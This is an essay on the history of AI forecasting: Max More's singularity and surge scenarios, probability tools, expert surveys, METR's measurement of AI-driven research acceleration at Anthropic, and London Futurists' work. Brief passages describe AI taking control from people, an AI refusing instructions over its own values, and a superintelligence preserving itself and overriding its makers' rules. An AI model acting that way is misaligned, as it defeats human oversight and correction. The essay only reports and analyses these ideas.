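### From business planning to "scenario learning"

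In May 2000 More told the extropians' mailing list that he was reading *The Art of the Long View*, Peter Schwartz's popular book on scenario planning. Sandberg (2000) replied that he had liked it, partly because Schwartz also encouraged readers to live with the future in mind.

A year later More published *Grasping the Future* (2001) on the business website ManyWorlds. He compared 20 methods, including extending a trend such as Moore's law, looking for historical cycles, counting patents and polling experts. He thought that extending a trend could be remarkably accurate in a narrow field, but that it failed when people applied it more broadly and ignored other trends. Scenario planners could still use most of these methods to collect material. He described their work in five steps:

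1. Choose a specific decision.
2. Identify the technological, economic, social and political forces that will affect it.
3. Separate what is already settled from what is uncertain.
4. Work out several clearly different futures from those forces.
5. Try the decision in each future. Adopt it if it works in all of them. Otherwise, hedge, or go ahead and watch for early signs that the wrong future is arriving.

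More preferred the phrase "scenario learning", which some practitioners had begun to use, because the exercise was supposed to improve people's understanding and to continue as events unfolded. Like Shell's planners, he distrusted sets of three scenarios. He recommended four or perhaps five, and warned that a larger set would probably be less usable. In February 2002 he gave a talk on scenario planning to the LA Futurists, as he mentioned in *Scenario planning paper featured on PlausibleFutures.com* (More, 2002).

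### Three meanings of "Singularity"

Later that month, in his published dialogue with Kurzweil, More separated three ideas that people were calling the Singularity.

One was a horizon past which nobody can say anything useful about the future. Some people expected to reach it on a particular date, often around 2035. Max More pointed out that it might keep moving instead. As change speeds up, people can see fewer years ahead, but they can still see some distance. Kurzweil added that people who had enhanced their minds could follow changes that nobody can follow today.

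In another scenario, which More associated with Hans Moravec, AI takes over progress. Superintelligent AI follows immediately from human-level AI, and people have no guaranteed place in what comes next. In the happier versions, the machines help people catch up by uploading them.

The third was More's Surge, in which change never becomes infinite and people move beyond their present limits in stages. More thought it fairly likely, for example, that people would live much longer before anyone achieved superintelligence. He expected this kind of Singularity around the middle of the century, not before 2020 and probably not after 2100.

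Yudkowsky later used a similar division in a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, separating the subject into an event horizon, an intelligence explosion and accelerating change. Accelerating change differs slightly from More's surge. In its strong form, it follows smooth curves that allow people to predict dates, whereas More expected an uneven process and did not trust precise dates.

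He also had a moral reason to prefer a surge. He feared that belief in sudden change would become belief in a "Future Rapture", in which somebody else's work saves everyone. He complained that a "distressing number" of people who hoped to live for centuries apparently did not exercise or eat well, because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time.

In 2002 More and Kurzweil differed only slightly. Kurzweil remarked that his date of 2045 was perhaps only five years from More's best guess. He also called his double exponential growth model a "surge" because it never reached infinity.

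### The ten futures

More published *Singularity and Surge Scenarios* on his blog in June 2009. He argued that Kurzweil's vision had become so successful that people discussed only whether they believed in it. Some readers thought the Singularity was obvious and inevitable, and others thought it was a silly fantasy. He wanted a more varied set of futures, so he combined five degrees of change with two ways each might come about.

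| Degree of change | Voluntary | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | "U-Turn": people abandon some or all technology | "Hard Return": a global war or a worldwide theocracy has the same effect |
| Stationary | "Steady State": everyone keeps existing technology and develops nothing new | "Full Stop": rulers hold technology at a fixed level by force |
| Linear | "Strolling": slow, gradual progress | "Marching": the same progress under central direction |
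| Surge | "Emergent Surge": progress accelerates without central control | "Forced Surge": a central plan drives the acceleration |
| Singularity | "Humanity-Positive Singularity", for example through Friendly AI | A Singularity that turns out badly for humanity |

More found it hard to imagine a worldwide U-Turn, though he thought one might happen if people grew exhausted by the complexity of modern life and a new religion or philosophy gave them a way to act on that exhaustion.

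More considered Steady State "quite implausible" unless science had nothing left to discover. The Amish were a partial example of a stationary society, although most of them adopt new tools that suit their way of life. Bill Joy's call to give up certain technologies was also a partial version of the scenario. He found Full Stop more plausible. One variant was "Hard Green", in which extreme environmentalists take control. His historical example was western Europe from about 500 to 1000, or perhaps until 1350. The example was poor because Europeans had begun making spectacles and mechanical clocks before 1350, and no central power was forcing them to stop inventing.

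More thought that most people expect linear progress, which he also called the "Boring Future". He saw little need to distinguish Strolling from Marching, so he effectively had nine scenarios.

In a surge, progress is exponential at least some of the time, with slowdowns in between. Max More expected far greater change between 2010 and 2060 than in the 50 years before. Linear progress would bring the same amount of change in both periods. If the pace doubled every 25 years, the later period would bring four times as much.

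More defined the Singularity row both as the sudden arrival of superintelligence and as double exponential progress, which is extremely fast but has no sudden break. Under the second definition, the model that Kurzweil had called a surge in 2002 now counted as a Singularity. A reader could therefore put Kurzweil in either the surge row or the Singularity row, although More was most interested in the difference between them.

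### Problems with the grid

Hervé Musseau, who commented on the post, objected to the names of the last two cells. He argued that a Singularity that nobody directs could easily produce an unfriendly AI, and that an authoritarian ruler might force researchers to build a friendly one. He was right, because More had defined his second axis both by how change comes about and by "the form it ends up taking", and in the bottom row it became a contrast between good and bad outcomes. The mistake matters because anyone who accepts the grid also accepts a political conclusion, that freedom leads to a good Singularity and central control to a bad one.

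Another commenter, Stefano Vaj, feared a future that did not fit any cell. In his "Brave New World", people keep slightly better technology than today's and use it to prevent further fundamental change. He described this as a semi-permanent Full Stop "with a hint of Strolling". More had allowed for such mixtures in 2001, when he wrote that the real future would probably contain elements of several scenarios.

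By his own advice, ten scenarios were too many. An extra axis would separate control from outcome but double the number to 20. It would be better to choose a decision first and drop the futures that make no difference to it. More did not start from a decision, name early signs that would show which future was arriving, or test a policy in any of the scenarios. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of scenario techniques, defines a futures project as including its objectives, team, resources and methods. More had published one product that such a project might use. He recognised this, and offered the scenarios "suitably fleshed out" as a starting point for discussion.

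More gave no probabilities either, but this was less of a failing. Scenario planners often avoid them, and he did say which futures he found implausible. Probabilities are necessary, though, when a policy would work well in one future and badly in another.

### One policy in three futures

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040. A planner could test this policy against three of More's scenarios. The arrival dates below are invented for the example.

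| | Strolling | Emergent Surge | Harmful Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence without a delay** | After 2040 | 2034 | 2028 |
| **Time gained** | None | Six years | Twelve years |
| **Main effect** | Slows useful research and prevents nothing | Gives institutions time to adapt but postpones medical and economic benefits | Gives researchers time to make superintelligence safe, if every country complies |
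| **Early sign** | AI stops adding to the speed of AI research | AI speeds up research at a regular pace | Each further speed-up comes sooner than the last |

The delay is a mistake in the first future, debatable in the second and very valuable in the third, so it fails More's test of working in every future. Some preparations for a delay might pass. A government could register large data centres and require AI companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research. This would be a fairly small burden in any of the three futures, and officials would need the information to enforce a delay. The government could then wait for the early sign of a Singularity before ordering the delay, but by then it might have only months to act.

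Whether to order the delay depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose the delay does 5 units of harm in Strolling or Emergent Surge and 45 units of good in the harmful Singularity. The delay is then worth ordering if the chance of that Singularity is above 10%. If some countries cheat and the benefit falls to 20 units, the chance has to be above 20%. People who disagree about the policy could use this calculation to find out whether they disagree about the odds, the harm or the enforcement.

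The example also shows another problem with More's second axis. A government that enforced the delay would be directing progress from the centre, which would move the world towards the authoritarian column. But the axes of a scenario grid should describe things the planner cannot control. It made sense for Shell's French company to plan for France either keeping or dropping its oil rules, because the company could not decide which would happen. A government chooses how much control to exercise, so it should treat that control as part of the policy it is testing.

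### More's reasons for expecting a surge

In 2009, More listed several factors that favoured a surge over a Singularity. People adopt new technology slowly, organisations resist change, and companies do not want to abandon equipment they have already paid for. Activists and regulators can also make a technology much more expensive, as happened with American nuclear power. He also listed cognitive biases and the possibility that nobody would manage to build superintelligent AI. Failure to build it would remove the main cause of a Singularity, while the other factors would slow its effects.

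More knew from his work with businesses that organisations can be slow to change. He had told Kurzweil in 2002 that companies often failed with new customer-management software, even when the software worked, because they had not changed their procedures and staff incentives to suit it. He thought such obstacles might delay the transition by a couple of years or as many as 20. He had no way to model them, which was one reason he would not forecast a date.

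Kurzweil replied that organisations that cannot change will lose to those that can. Some farmers still ploughed with oxen, he said, but this had not slowed down Intel. This is a strong argument about when someone will build superintelligence, because that depends far more on the fastest company than on the average one. It is a weaker argument about how quickly society will change afterwards, because most hospitals, courts and factories are not the fastest organisations in their fields, and a more intelligent machine would still have to work with them.

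More kept to this position. He explained again in *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) that a Singularity looks exponential until the curve becomes vertical. In two 2025 newsletter essays, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August, he argued that economic, organisational and psychological obstacles would slow the change, and that human-level AI would not lead automatically to superintelligence.

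A reader responded to the August essay with figures showing that American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020. Annual growth therefore fell from about 2.1% to 1.7%. In what appears to be his reply, More agreed that there was no trend towards faster economic growth, and added that AI might change this but "so far we have seen no sign". The figures are evidence against steady acceleration, which a surge also requires. They are weaker evidence against a sudden Singularity, because growth could be ordinary until shortly before one.

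In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco reports that he used to find extropian timelines unrealistic, but recent AI has made him much more optimistic. His friend More, by contrast, has grown more cautious and doubts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence.

### The evidence from Anthropic

In August 2026, leading AI developers said their technology had reached the singularity. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defined this as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. An AI-driven surge also fits this definition, so the developers could be describing either a surge or a Singularity.

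METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining data on Anthropic's models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025.

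The estimate is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts METR's range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

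Even knowing that progress is exactly twice as fast as before would not be enough to tell a surge from a Singularity, because the difference depends on how the speed changes next. Suppose the speed doubles again each time progress advances by what used to take two years. The next doubling then takes a year, the one after that six months, and the third three months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, which is a Singularity in the strictest sense. If each doubling instead requires twice as much progress as the one before, every doubling takes a year. This is a surge, but after five years progress would still be 64 times as fast as the old pace. If the speed stays at twice the old pace, progress is linear again.

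In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes seriously the possibility that the acceleration will compound. She writes that a naive extrapolation would then imply superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time, which counts against More's expectation that obstacles would appear early. The evidence would be stronger if METR had shown that no bottleneck exists.

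Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests where one might be. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of them. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If AI doubles research labour and computing stays the same, progress becomes only about 1.46 times as fast. Labour would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double the pace by itself. After allowing for extra computing, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli is writing about the computing that researchers use for experiments. Max More made much the same argument in 1998, when he said that a faster mind would still have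 to wait for experiments.

Anthropic's figures for code also fit More's view that slow parts of a process hold back fast ones. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, yet METR found that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast. The two figures use different starting periods, so they are only roughly comparable. However, the organisational obstacles that More emphasised seem to have been weak, at least inside an AI company.

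Anthropic's safety policy now includes the kind of early sign that More left out of his grid. The policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thought in early November that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, because of the progress it expected from future models.

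Such a sign is useful only if people recognise it in time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government could probably tolerate that delay of nearly four months in a surge with yearly doublings, but in the strict Singularity described above, the third doubling would take only three months.

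## Probability models and expert surveys, 2009 to 2014

### The case against detailed stories

More had complained that people discussed only one future, so he described ten. A month later, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) from the Singularity Institute presented *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* at a conference on computing and philosophy in Spain. They proposed that people state probabilities instead of telling stories about AI, and had built a web tool, The Uncertain Future, to help them do it.

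They objected to detailed stories for two reasons. First, so many things affect AI development that a few stories cannot cover the plausible futures, and the best-known futurists told only one. Second, experts trust a story too much when they can picture it easily. They based this second objection on a 1983 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one experiment, some professional forecasters judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. Others judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would also break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

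If a story has five steps and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only a 33% chance of coming true. Yet a reader who finds every step believable will probably believe the story. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that for many users of their tool, the future the user considered the main one had less than half of the total probability. Rayhawk and colleagues also criticised Kurzweil for giving dates without probabilities, and warned that policymakers who rely on such stories neglect the broad category of "everything else".

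This argument works better against Kurzweil than against scenario planners, who do not claim that any one of their stories will happen. Probabilities also leave out things a planner needs. A government that hears there is a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2030 still does not know who might build it or what early signs to look for.

### What users entered

MIRI's home page for the tool, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, describes a four-part questionnaire. Users estimated whether human-level AI was possible, how long it would take if life went on as usual, how likely a catastrophe was to interrupt the research, and how much "brain-boosting methods" might speed it up.

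Users answered most questions by adjusting a curve on a graph that appeared beside expert opinions. For the computing power needed to simulate a brain, they could load a curve based on Kurzweil's work, centred on about 10¹⁴·⁵ operations a second, or one based on Bostrom's, centred on about 10¹⁹·³. The centre of the second curve is roughly 60,000 times higher.

Most of the curves were log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This suits people who are unsure of a number's order of magnitude. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* treated probabilities as betting odds. It advised users to widen their curves and not simply adjust the defaults, because people are usually overconfident and tend to stay too close to a number they have just seen.

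The tool then combined the answers. For AI that copies the brain, it used the formula in *A5 Math*, one of the tool's technical pages:

P(brain-based AI by a given year) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware) × P(enough knowledge of the brain).

There is enough hardware when the best-funded project can buy the computing power needed, given its budget and how much computing power a dollar buys. Users also estimated when Moore's law would end.

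AI that did not copy the brain got much less attention. *A6 Math* explains that users guessed its arrival date directly. The tool then combined the two routes. If the routes are independent and have chances *a* and *b* of succeeding by a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is *a* + *b* − *ab*.

The most unusual questions were about using embryo selection to produce better scientists. Users estimated when laboratories would be able to select embryos over many generations, how widely parents would use the method, and how much better at research the resulting children would be. According to *A9 Math*, the tool counted nobody under 20 as a researcher. If enhanced scientists produced ten extra years' worth of progress by 2050, AI that would otherwise have arrived in 2060 would arrive in 2050. The tool had no separate question about AI systems speeding up AI research, which METR measured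 at Anthropic in 2026.

Users also entered the annual risk of nuclear war and of other disasters. The expert views they could choose from included Martin Hellman's estimate of a 1% annual chance of nuclear war between major powers, which implies a 45% chance over 60 years. The method in *A8 Math* allowed for the possibility that the world is unusually prone or unusually resistant to disaster throughout the period. For example, if the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but the chance of a disaster within 60 years falls to 37%.

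The final graph showed the chance, for each year up to 2070, that either AI or a disaster had ended "business as usual".

### An invented example

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much each part of the model can matter. Suppose that human-level AI needs about 10¹⁷ operations a second, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Suppose also that the best-funded project has 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2010 and that its computing power grows tenfold every five years.

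In 2010 the project's hardware is two orders of magnitude, or one standard deviation, below the central estimate. A bell curve has 16% of its area below that point, so there is a 16% chance that the project already has enough hardware. The chance rises to 50% by 2020, when the hardware has reached the central estimate, and to 84% by 2030, when it is one standard deviation above.

The next calculation adds a software delay. It assumes a 90% chance that AI is possible at all, and a 10% chance that researchers will understand the brain well enough by 2020, rising to 40% by 2030 and 70% by 2040. The catastrophe column assumes a risk of 1% a year from 2010.

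| Year | Enough hardware | Enough knowledge | Brain-based AI | Catastrophe | AI or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50% | 10% | 4.5% | 10% | 14% |
| 2030 | 84% | 40% | 30% | 18% | 43% |
| 2040 | 98% | 70% | 62% | 26% | 72% |

The hardware has a 50% chance of being ready by 2020, but AI does not reach 50% until about 2036, so a forecast based only on hardware would expect AI about 16 years too early. The last column reaches 50% in about 2032. Its formula, from *A10 Math*, has the same form as the one for combining the two kinds of AI. A catastrophe would also stop AI research, so the chance that AI arrives by 2040 without a catastrophe stopping it first is between 46% and 62%.

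Uncertainty about the project's budget would flatten the hardware curve. If the budget is uncertain by one order of magnitude, the combined standard deviation is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 orders of magnitude. This raises the estimated chance of having enough hardware in 2010 to 19% and lowers the estimate for 2030 to 81%.

The weakest assumption is that the uncertainties are independent, which the tool's makers admitted was false. For example, if a rough copy of the brain is enough, researchers need both less hardware and less knowledge of the brain. In the most extreme case, whenever researchers have enough knowledge, they also have enough hardware. The chance of AI by 2020 is then 0.9 × 10%, or 9%, which is double the figure in the table.

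### Who used the tool, and why it faded

There is little evidence of how many people used The Uncertain Future. One person who took the questionnaire twice and posted the results online got a 90% chance of AI by 2070 and a 48% chance of a catastrophe. The combined chance of either event reached 50% around 2029, and the later the first one came, the more likely it was to be AI. The user wondered whether the best policy might be to prevent other disasters while delaying AGI, which was the kind of reasoning the tool's makers wanted to encourage.

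Other users could not get that far, including one who complained that the boxes kept returning to their old values and gave up after the sixth question. The tool needed Java 6, and some features did not work in Internet Explorer. By 2013 browsers were abandoning Java, and another user pointed this out when asking for a new version. The home page had MIRI's new name but still had instructions to install Java. Rayhawk and colleagues had called the tool an early trial and hoped to build a platform where people could improve the model together. By then MIRI was moving its effort from public education to mathematics.

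The questions also went out of date. One view offered on *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI projects?* was that the leading project was unlikely to have more than $10 million for computers. AI companies have since spent billions. A budget a thousand times larger buys three more orders of magnitude of computing power, which in the invented example shortens the wait by 15 years. Today's large models also weren't developed by copying the brain, so the tool would have covered them only through the single direct guess in question six.

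Others later returned to the method. A researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy studied the brain's computing power again, partly because it might help estimate how much computing power developers need to train AI. A second Open Philanthropy report estimated the chance of AGI from the time, researchers and computing power devoted to it. The AI Futures Project now publishes its own interactive model. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* again argues that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world.

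### Three surveys of interested people

The tool let users enter their own beliefs. Others from the same circles asked experts for theirs. In March 2009 Ben Goertzel and two colleagues questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers trying to build general AI. All but four said they were actively doing AI research. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, gave the highlights to readers of *H+ Magazine* before the full paper appeared as Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), *How long until human-level AI?*

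They asked about four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third grader, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and exceeding human intelligence. The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Respondents disagreed about which of the first three milestones would come soonest. One thought an AI might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a child, which was a good description of what later happened.

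The respondents were much less perceptive about money. When asked to imagine $100 billion a year for AGI research, they changed their predicted dates by only a few years, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. (A typing error reduced the sum to $1 billion on some forms.) Many thought that progress depended on breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and several thought so much money would slow the field down. They were probably imagining larger grants for researchers. Companies later spent most heavily on computing, which helped a great deal.

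Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their results broadly agreed with two earlier polls. In one, run online in 2007 by the futurist Bruce Klein, most of the 888 respondents expected human-level AI within half a century. The other, from the AI@50 conference in 2006, does not match their results. There, 41% of respondents thought that computers would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% chose "never". The questions differed, and most of the AI@50 respondents were academics who did not work on AGI. Goertzel and colleagues surveyed people at a conference on building AGI, which those who think it impossible have little reason to attend.

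In January 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled attendees at another conference, on the future of machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported 35 replies, from about 41% of those present. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", assuming no global catastrophe. The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. Many respondents gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so they did not divide mainly into optimists and pessimists.

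The median respondent gave IBM's Watson computer a 64.5% chance of beating human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and it won within weeks. Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between philosophers and AI researchers, but some groups had only six to eight people, so only a very large difference would have shown up. In *When will we get our robot overlords?*, Sandberg (2011) admitted that the survey "doesn't prove anything in particular". He thought that people who answer such surveys seem to share a similar mental model.

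For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom tried to reach a wider range of people by sending a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The combined medians, given in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

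| Group | Replies | Response rate | Even odds of human-level AI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
| Greek Association for AI | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
| Top 100 AI researchers | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 50% |

People at the AGI conferences expected human-level AI ten years earlier than the top researchers did, and they were far more confident that superintelligence would follow. Optimists may be more likely to attend such conferences, which could explain both differences. The top researchers' date is also uncertain because 71 of the 100 did not reply. If all 71 expected human-level AI after 2050, only about 15% of the 100 expected it by then.

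Müller and Bostrom warned in their invitation that the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody answered, but fewer than a third did. They also told researchers that Bostrom would use the answers in his forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. PT-AI's results page shows that 28 of the 170 respondents said there would never be a 90% chance of human-level AI. The published averages leave out these answers, which makes the 90% date look earlier than it should.

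### Larger surveys and the position in 2026

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), last updated in 2024, lists 20 surveys going back to 1972. The later surveys reached many more researchers because they went to everyone who had published at major machine-learning conferences.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 (Turing test) | 21 | Not given | 2020 | 2040 |
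| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | 41% | 2028 | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2022 | 461 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | 1,714 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 |

The dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys are about 20 years later than those from AGI-09 and from Müller and Bostrom. Part of the gap may exist because optimists were more interested in the early surveys. AI Impacts points out that people who work on AGI were probably hopeful before they started, and that people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. The later surveys also used a higher standard, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

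Wording can matter even more than the choice of respondents. In 2016, researchers gave median dates of 2056 or later when asked about tasks, but 2106 or later when asked about occupations. Instead of asking for forecasts, Robin Hanson asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the past 20 years. About half of the answers were between 5 and 10%, which implies that reaching human ability would take at least 200 years in total at a steady pace, but progress did not stay steady.

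There are also general reasons to doubt the dates experts give. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions that Singularity Institute researchers had collected. Experts' predictions disagreed widely and closely resembled both non-experts' predictions and earlier ones that had failed. Predictors often put AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were writing. Some did not take the question very seriously. In a collection of guesses published by the World Economic Forum (2018), Goertzel chose 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday.

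Linear interpolation between the median dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey gives a 19% chance of human-level AI by 2026. Someone who held that median view in 2012, and learned only that human-level AI had not arrived by 2026, should move their date for even odds from 2040 to about 2048. Researchers instead moved theirs 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT appeared. The newest large survey, of 1,580 researchers, dates from December 2024, according to Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, so its respondents had not yet seen AI speed up Anthropic's research.

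## London Futurists and the Foresight Institute

The Uncertain Future went out of use within a few years, but two groups close to transhumanism have kept describing possible futures for AI, mostly in words. London Futurists holds public meetings, and the Foresight Institute invites specialists to workshops and publishes reports of their discussions.

### Meetings, stories and a podcast

David Wood, a co-founder of the smartphone software company Symbian, organised his first futurist meeting in London on 15 March 2008. He advertised it through the Facebook group of UK Humanity+, a British transhumanist group. In *100 not out*, Wood (2015) recalled adopting the name "London Futurists" in 2009, when he began using Meetup, a website for organising local groups. The neutral name let people attend without joining a movement. He held 21 events in 2013 and 21 in 2014, and charged £5 to cover room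 hire.

London Futurists' mission is "serious analysis of radical scenarios for the disruptions ahead". The group says on its website that technology, politics, the economy and the environment affect one another in ways nobody can predict with certainty, so people have to consider many possible futures. It also posts recordings of its meetings and has a separate collection of videos about scenarios.

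London Futurists meetings are less structured than a scenario-planning exercise. For a pub discussion on 13 February 2026, the group listed 16 changes that might happen before 2035. In one, an AI refuses some instructions because they conflict with its own values. In another, one country uses a temporary lead in technology to take control of all the others. The organisers also wanted people to discuss combinations of these changes, but 16 changes make 120 pairs, so an evening could cover only a few. Such a discussion can widen people's ideas about the future, but it does not follow Max More's 2001 advice to test a decision in each scenario.

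Wood has also written scenarios himself. The narrator of his *Dateline: 1st January 2036* (2024) is an isolated AI that is running out of power after humanity has died out. It recalls real events that people failed to learn from, such as the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which North Korean hackers released malicious software that they did not fully understand and could not control. Another is the 1995 attack in which the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison gas in the Tokyo subway. The cult had recruited many graduates of leading universities, which Wood offers as evidence against the belief that more intelligent beings are bound to be kinder. Yudkowsky once held this belief about superintelligence.

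Wood sums up the lesson of Aum Shinrikyo with the formula "Adverse motivation + Technology + Knowledge + Vulnerability = Catastrophe". Multiplication would fit his example better than addition, because one factor close to zero keeps a product close to zero. The cult had the motive and had collected dangerous materials, including samples of anthrax and Ebola, but it lacked the skill to kill on the scale it wanted. Multiplication also strengthens his point about AI, which he expects to increase both technology and knowledge, since doubling both would make the danger four times as great.

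Wood called the story a "self-unfulfilling scenario" because he hoped readers would prevent it, so nobody can judge it by whether it comes true. Like the detailed stories that Rayhawk and colleagues criticised, it may seem more likely than it is, but it describes specific failures that governments and companies could correct.

London Futurists has a large membership, but few members come to any one event. By late 2025 it had 9,932 members, the most of any of the 64 groups on Meetup's *Futurology* page. That is more than three times the membership of the World Transhumanist Association in 2005, although joining a Meetup group takes only a few clicks. Four events in early 2026 had between 21 and 32 sign-ups each, and an April webinar on transhumanism had 45, less than 0.5% of the membership. These figures exclude anyone who registered only on Zoom, and the organisers capped the February pub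 meeting at 30 people.

Wood and the writer Calum Chace also present a podcast, which reached its 129th episode in May 2026. It was then 93rd in Apple's British technology chart, according to My Podcast Data's *London Futurists* page. Its guests have included outsiders such as Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, and Tim Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords who had chaired its committee on AI. Both appeared in March 2023. Clement-Jones already knew the subject well, so his appearance doesn't show that the podcast influenced Parliament.

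### The Vital Syllabus

Wood thought people would resist his proposals for governing AI because their education had not prepared them for the ideas. He therefore began the Vital Syllabus, a free collection of teaching material on 24 subjects. Transpolitica's *Uplifting education*, a chapter of Wood's book *The Singularity Principles*, says the material should be free to use, clear, engaging, focused and trustworthy.

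The syllabus starts with learning how to learn and goes on to communication, health, economics, democracy and science. Subject 9 is foresight, subject 19 is transhumanism, and subject 22 is "landmines", Wood's word for the biggest risks ahead. The Singularity comes 23rd, followed only by "ultimate futures". Someone who worked through the list in order would learn to handle numbers and uncertainty before reaching superintelligence, which is good preparation for the topic.

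The Singularity module is about "options for the advent of artificial superintelligence". In Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*, Wood defines the Singularity as the time when AIs might take control of the world from people, whereas Kurzweil defines it as a merger of people and machines. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, another chapter of Wood's book, explains that the break with the past would come because humans would no longer be the most intelligent species. Wood separates the question of how urgently people should act before superintelligence arrives from questions about timing afterward.

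One video in the syllabus covers what Wood calls the "Singularity Shadow", the attitudes that put outsiders off the subject, including overconfidence about when the Singularity will come and whether it will be good. In a 2022 London Futurists podcast on the same theme, Wood estimated a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050, adding that the timing depended on what people did. Both dates are three years later than the medians in the 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers.

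Like Steve Omohundro, Wood thinks that almost any goal would give a superintelligence a reason to preserve itself, even if it had no human emotions. He adds that it might notice contradictions in its design and override the moral rules its makers tried to build in. He concludes that nobody should create an all-powerful AI until people are sure it will respect human flourishing. This standard is demanding because no test of a weaker system can establish how a much more powerful one will behave.

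In another essay for Mindplex Magazine, Wood described four reactions to the unpredictability that Vinge wrote about. People may deny that superintelligence is possible, decide that nothing can be done, trust that all will be well, or try to change how developers build AI. Wood calls himself a "Singularity activist", and his material gives people much more to do than Kurzweil's did.

The Alternative Global's *What do we really need to be educated in* welcomed the syllabus in 2022, but the site had also praised Wood's earlier projects. The syllabus also advocates transhumanism, describing it as "a philosophy particularly suited to the 2020s", whereas a school would probably want to give critics equal space.

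### The Millennium Project and the United Nations

Wood reached people outside transhumanism most clearly through the Millennium Project, an international network for research on the future. The project is not transhumanist. Wood co-chairs its British branch, according to The Org's *David Wood*. Its executive director, Jerome Glenn, had used scenarios before. The project's 2019 study of work and technology described three versions of 2050: one mixed, one with political and economic turmoil, and one in which people no longer needed jobs and could choose what to do with their lives.

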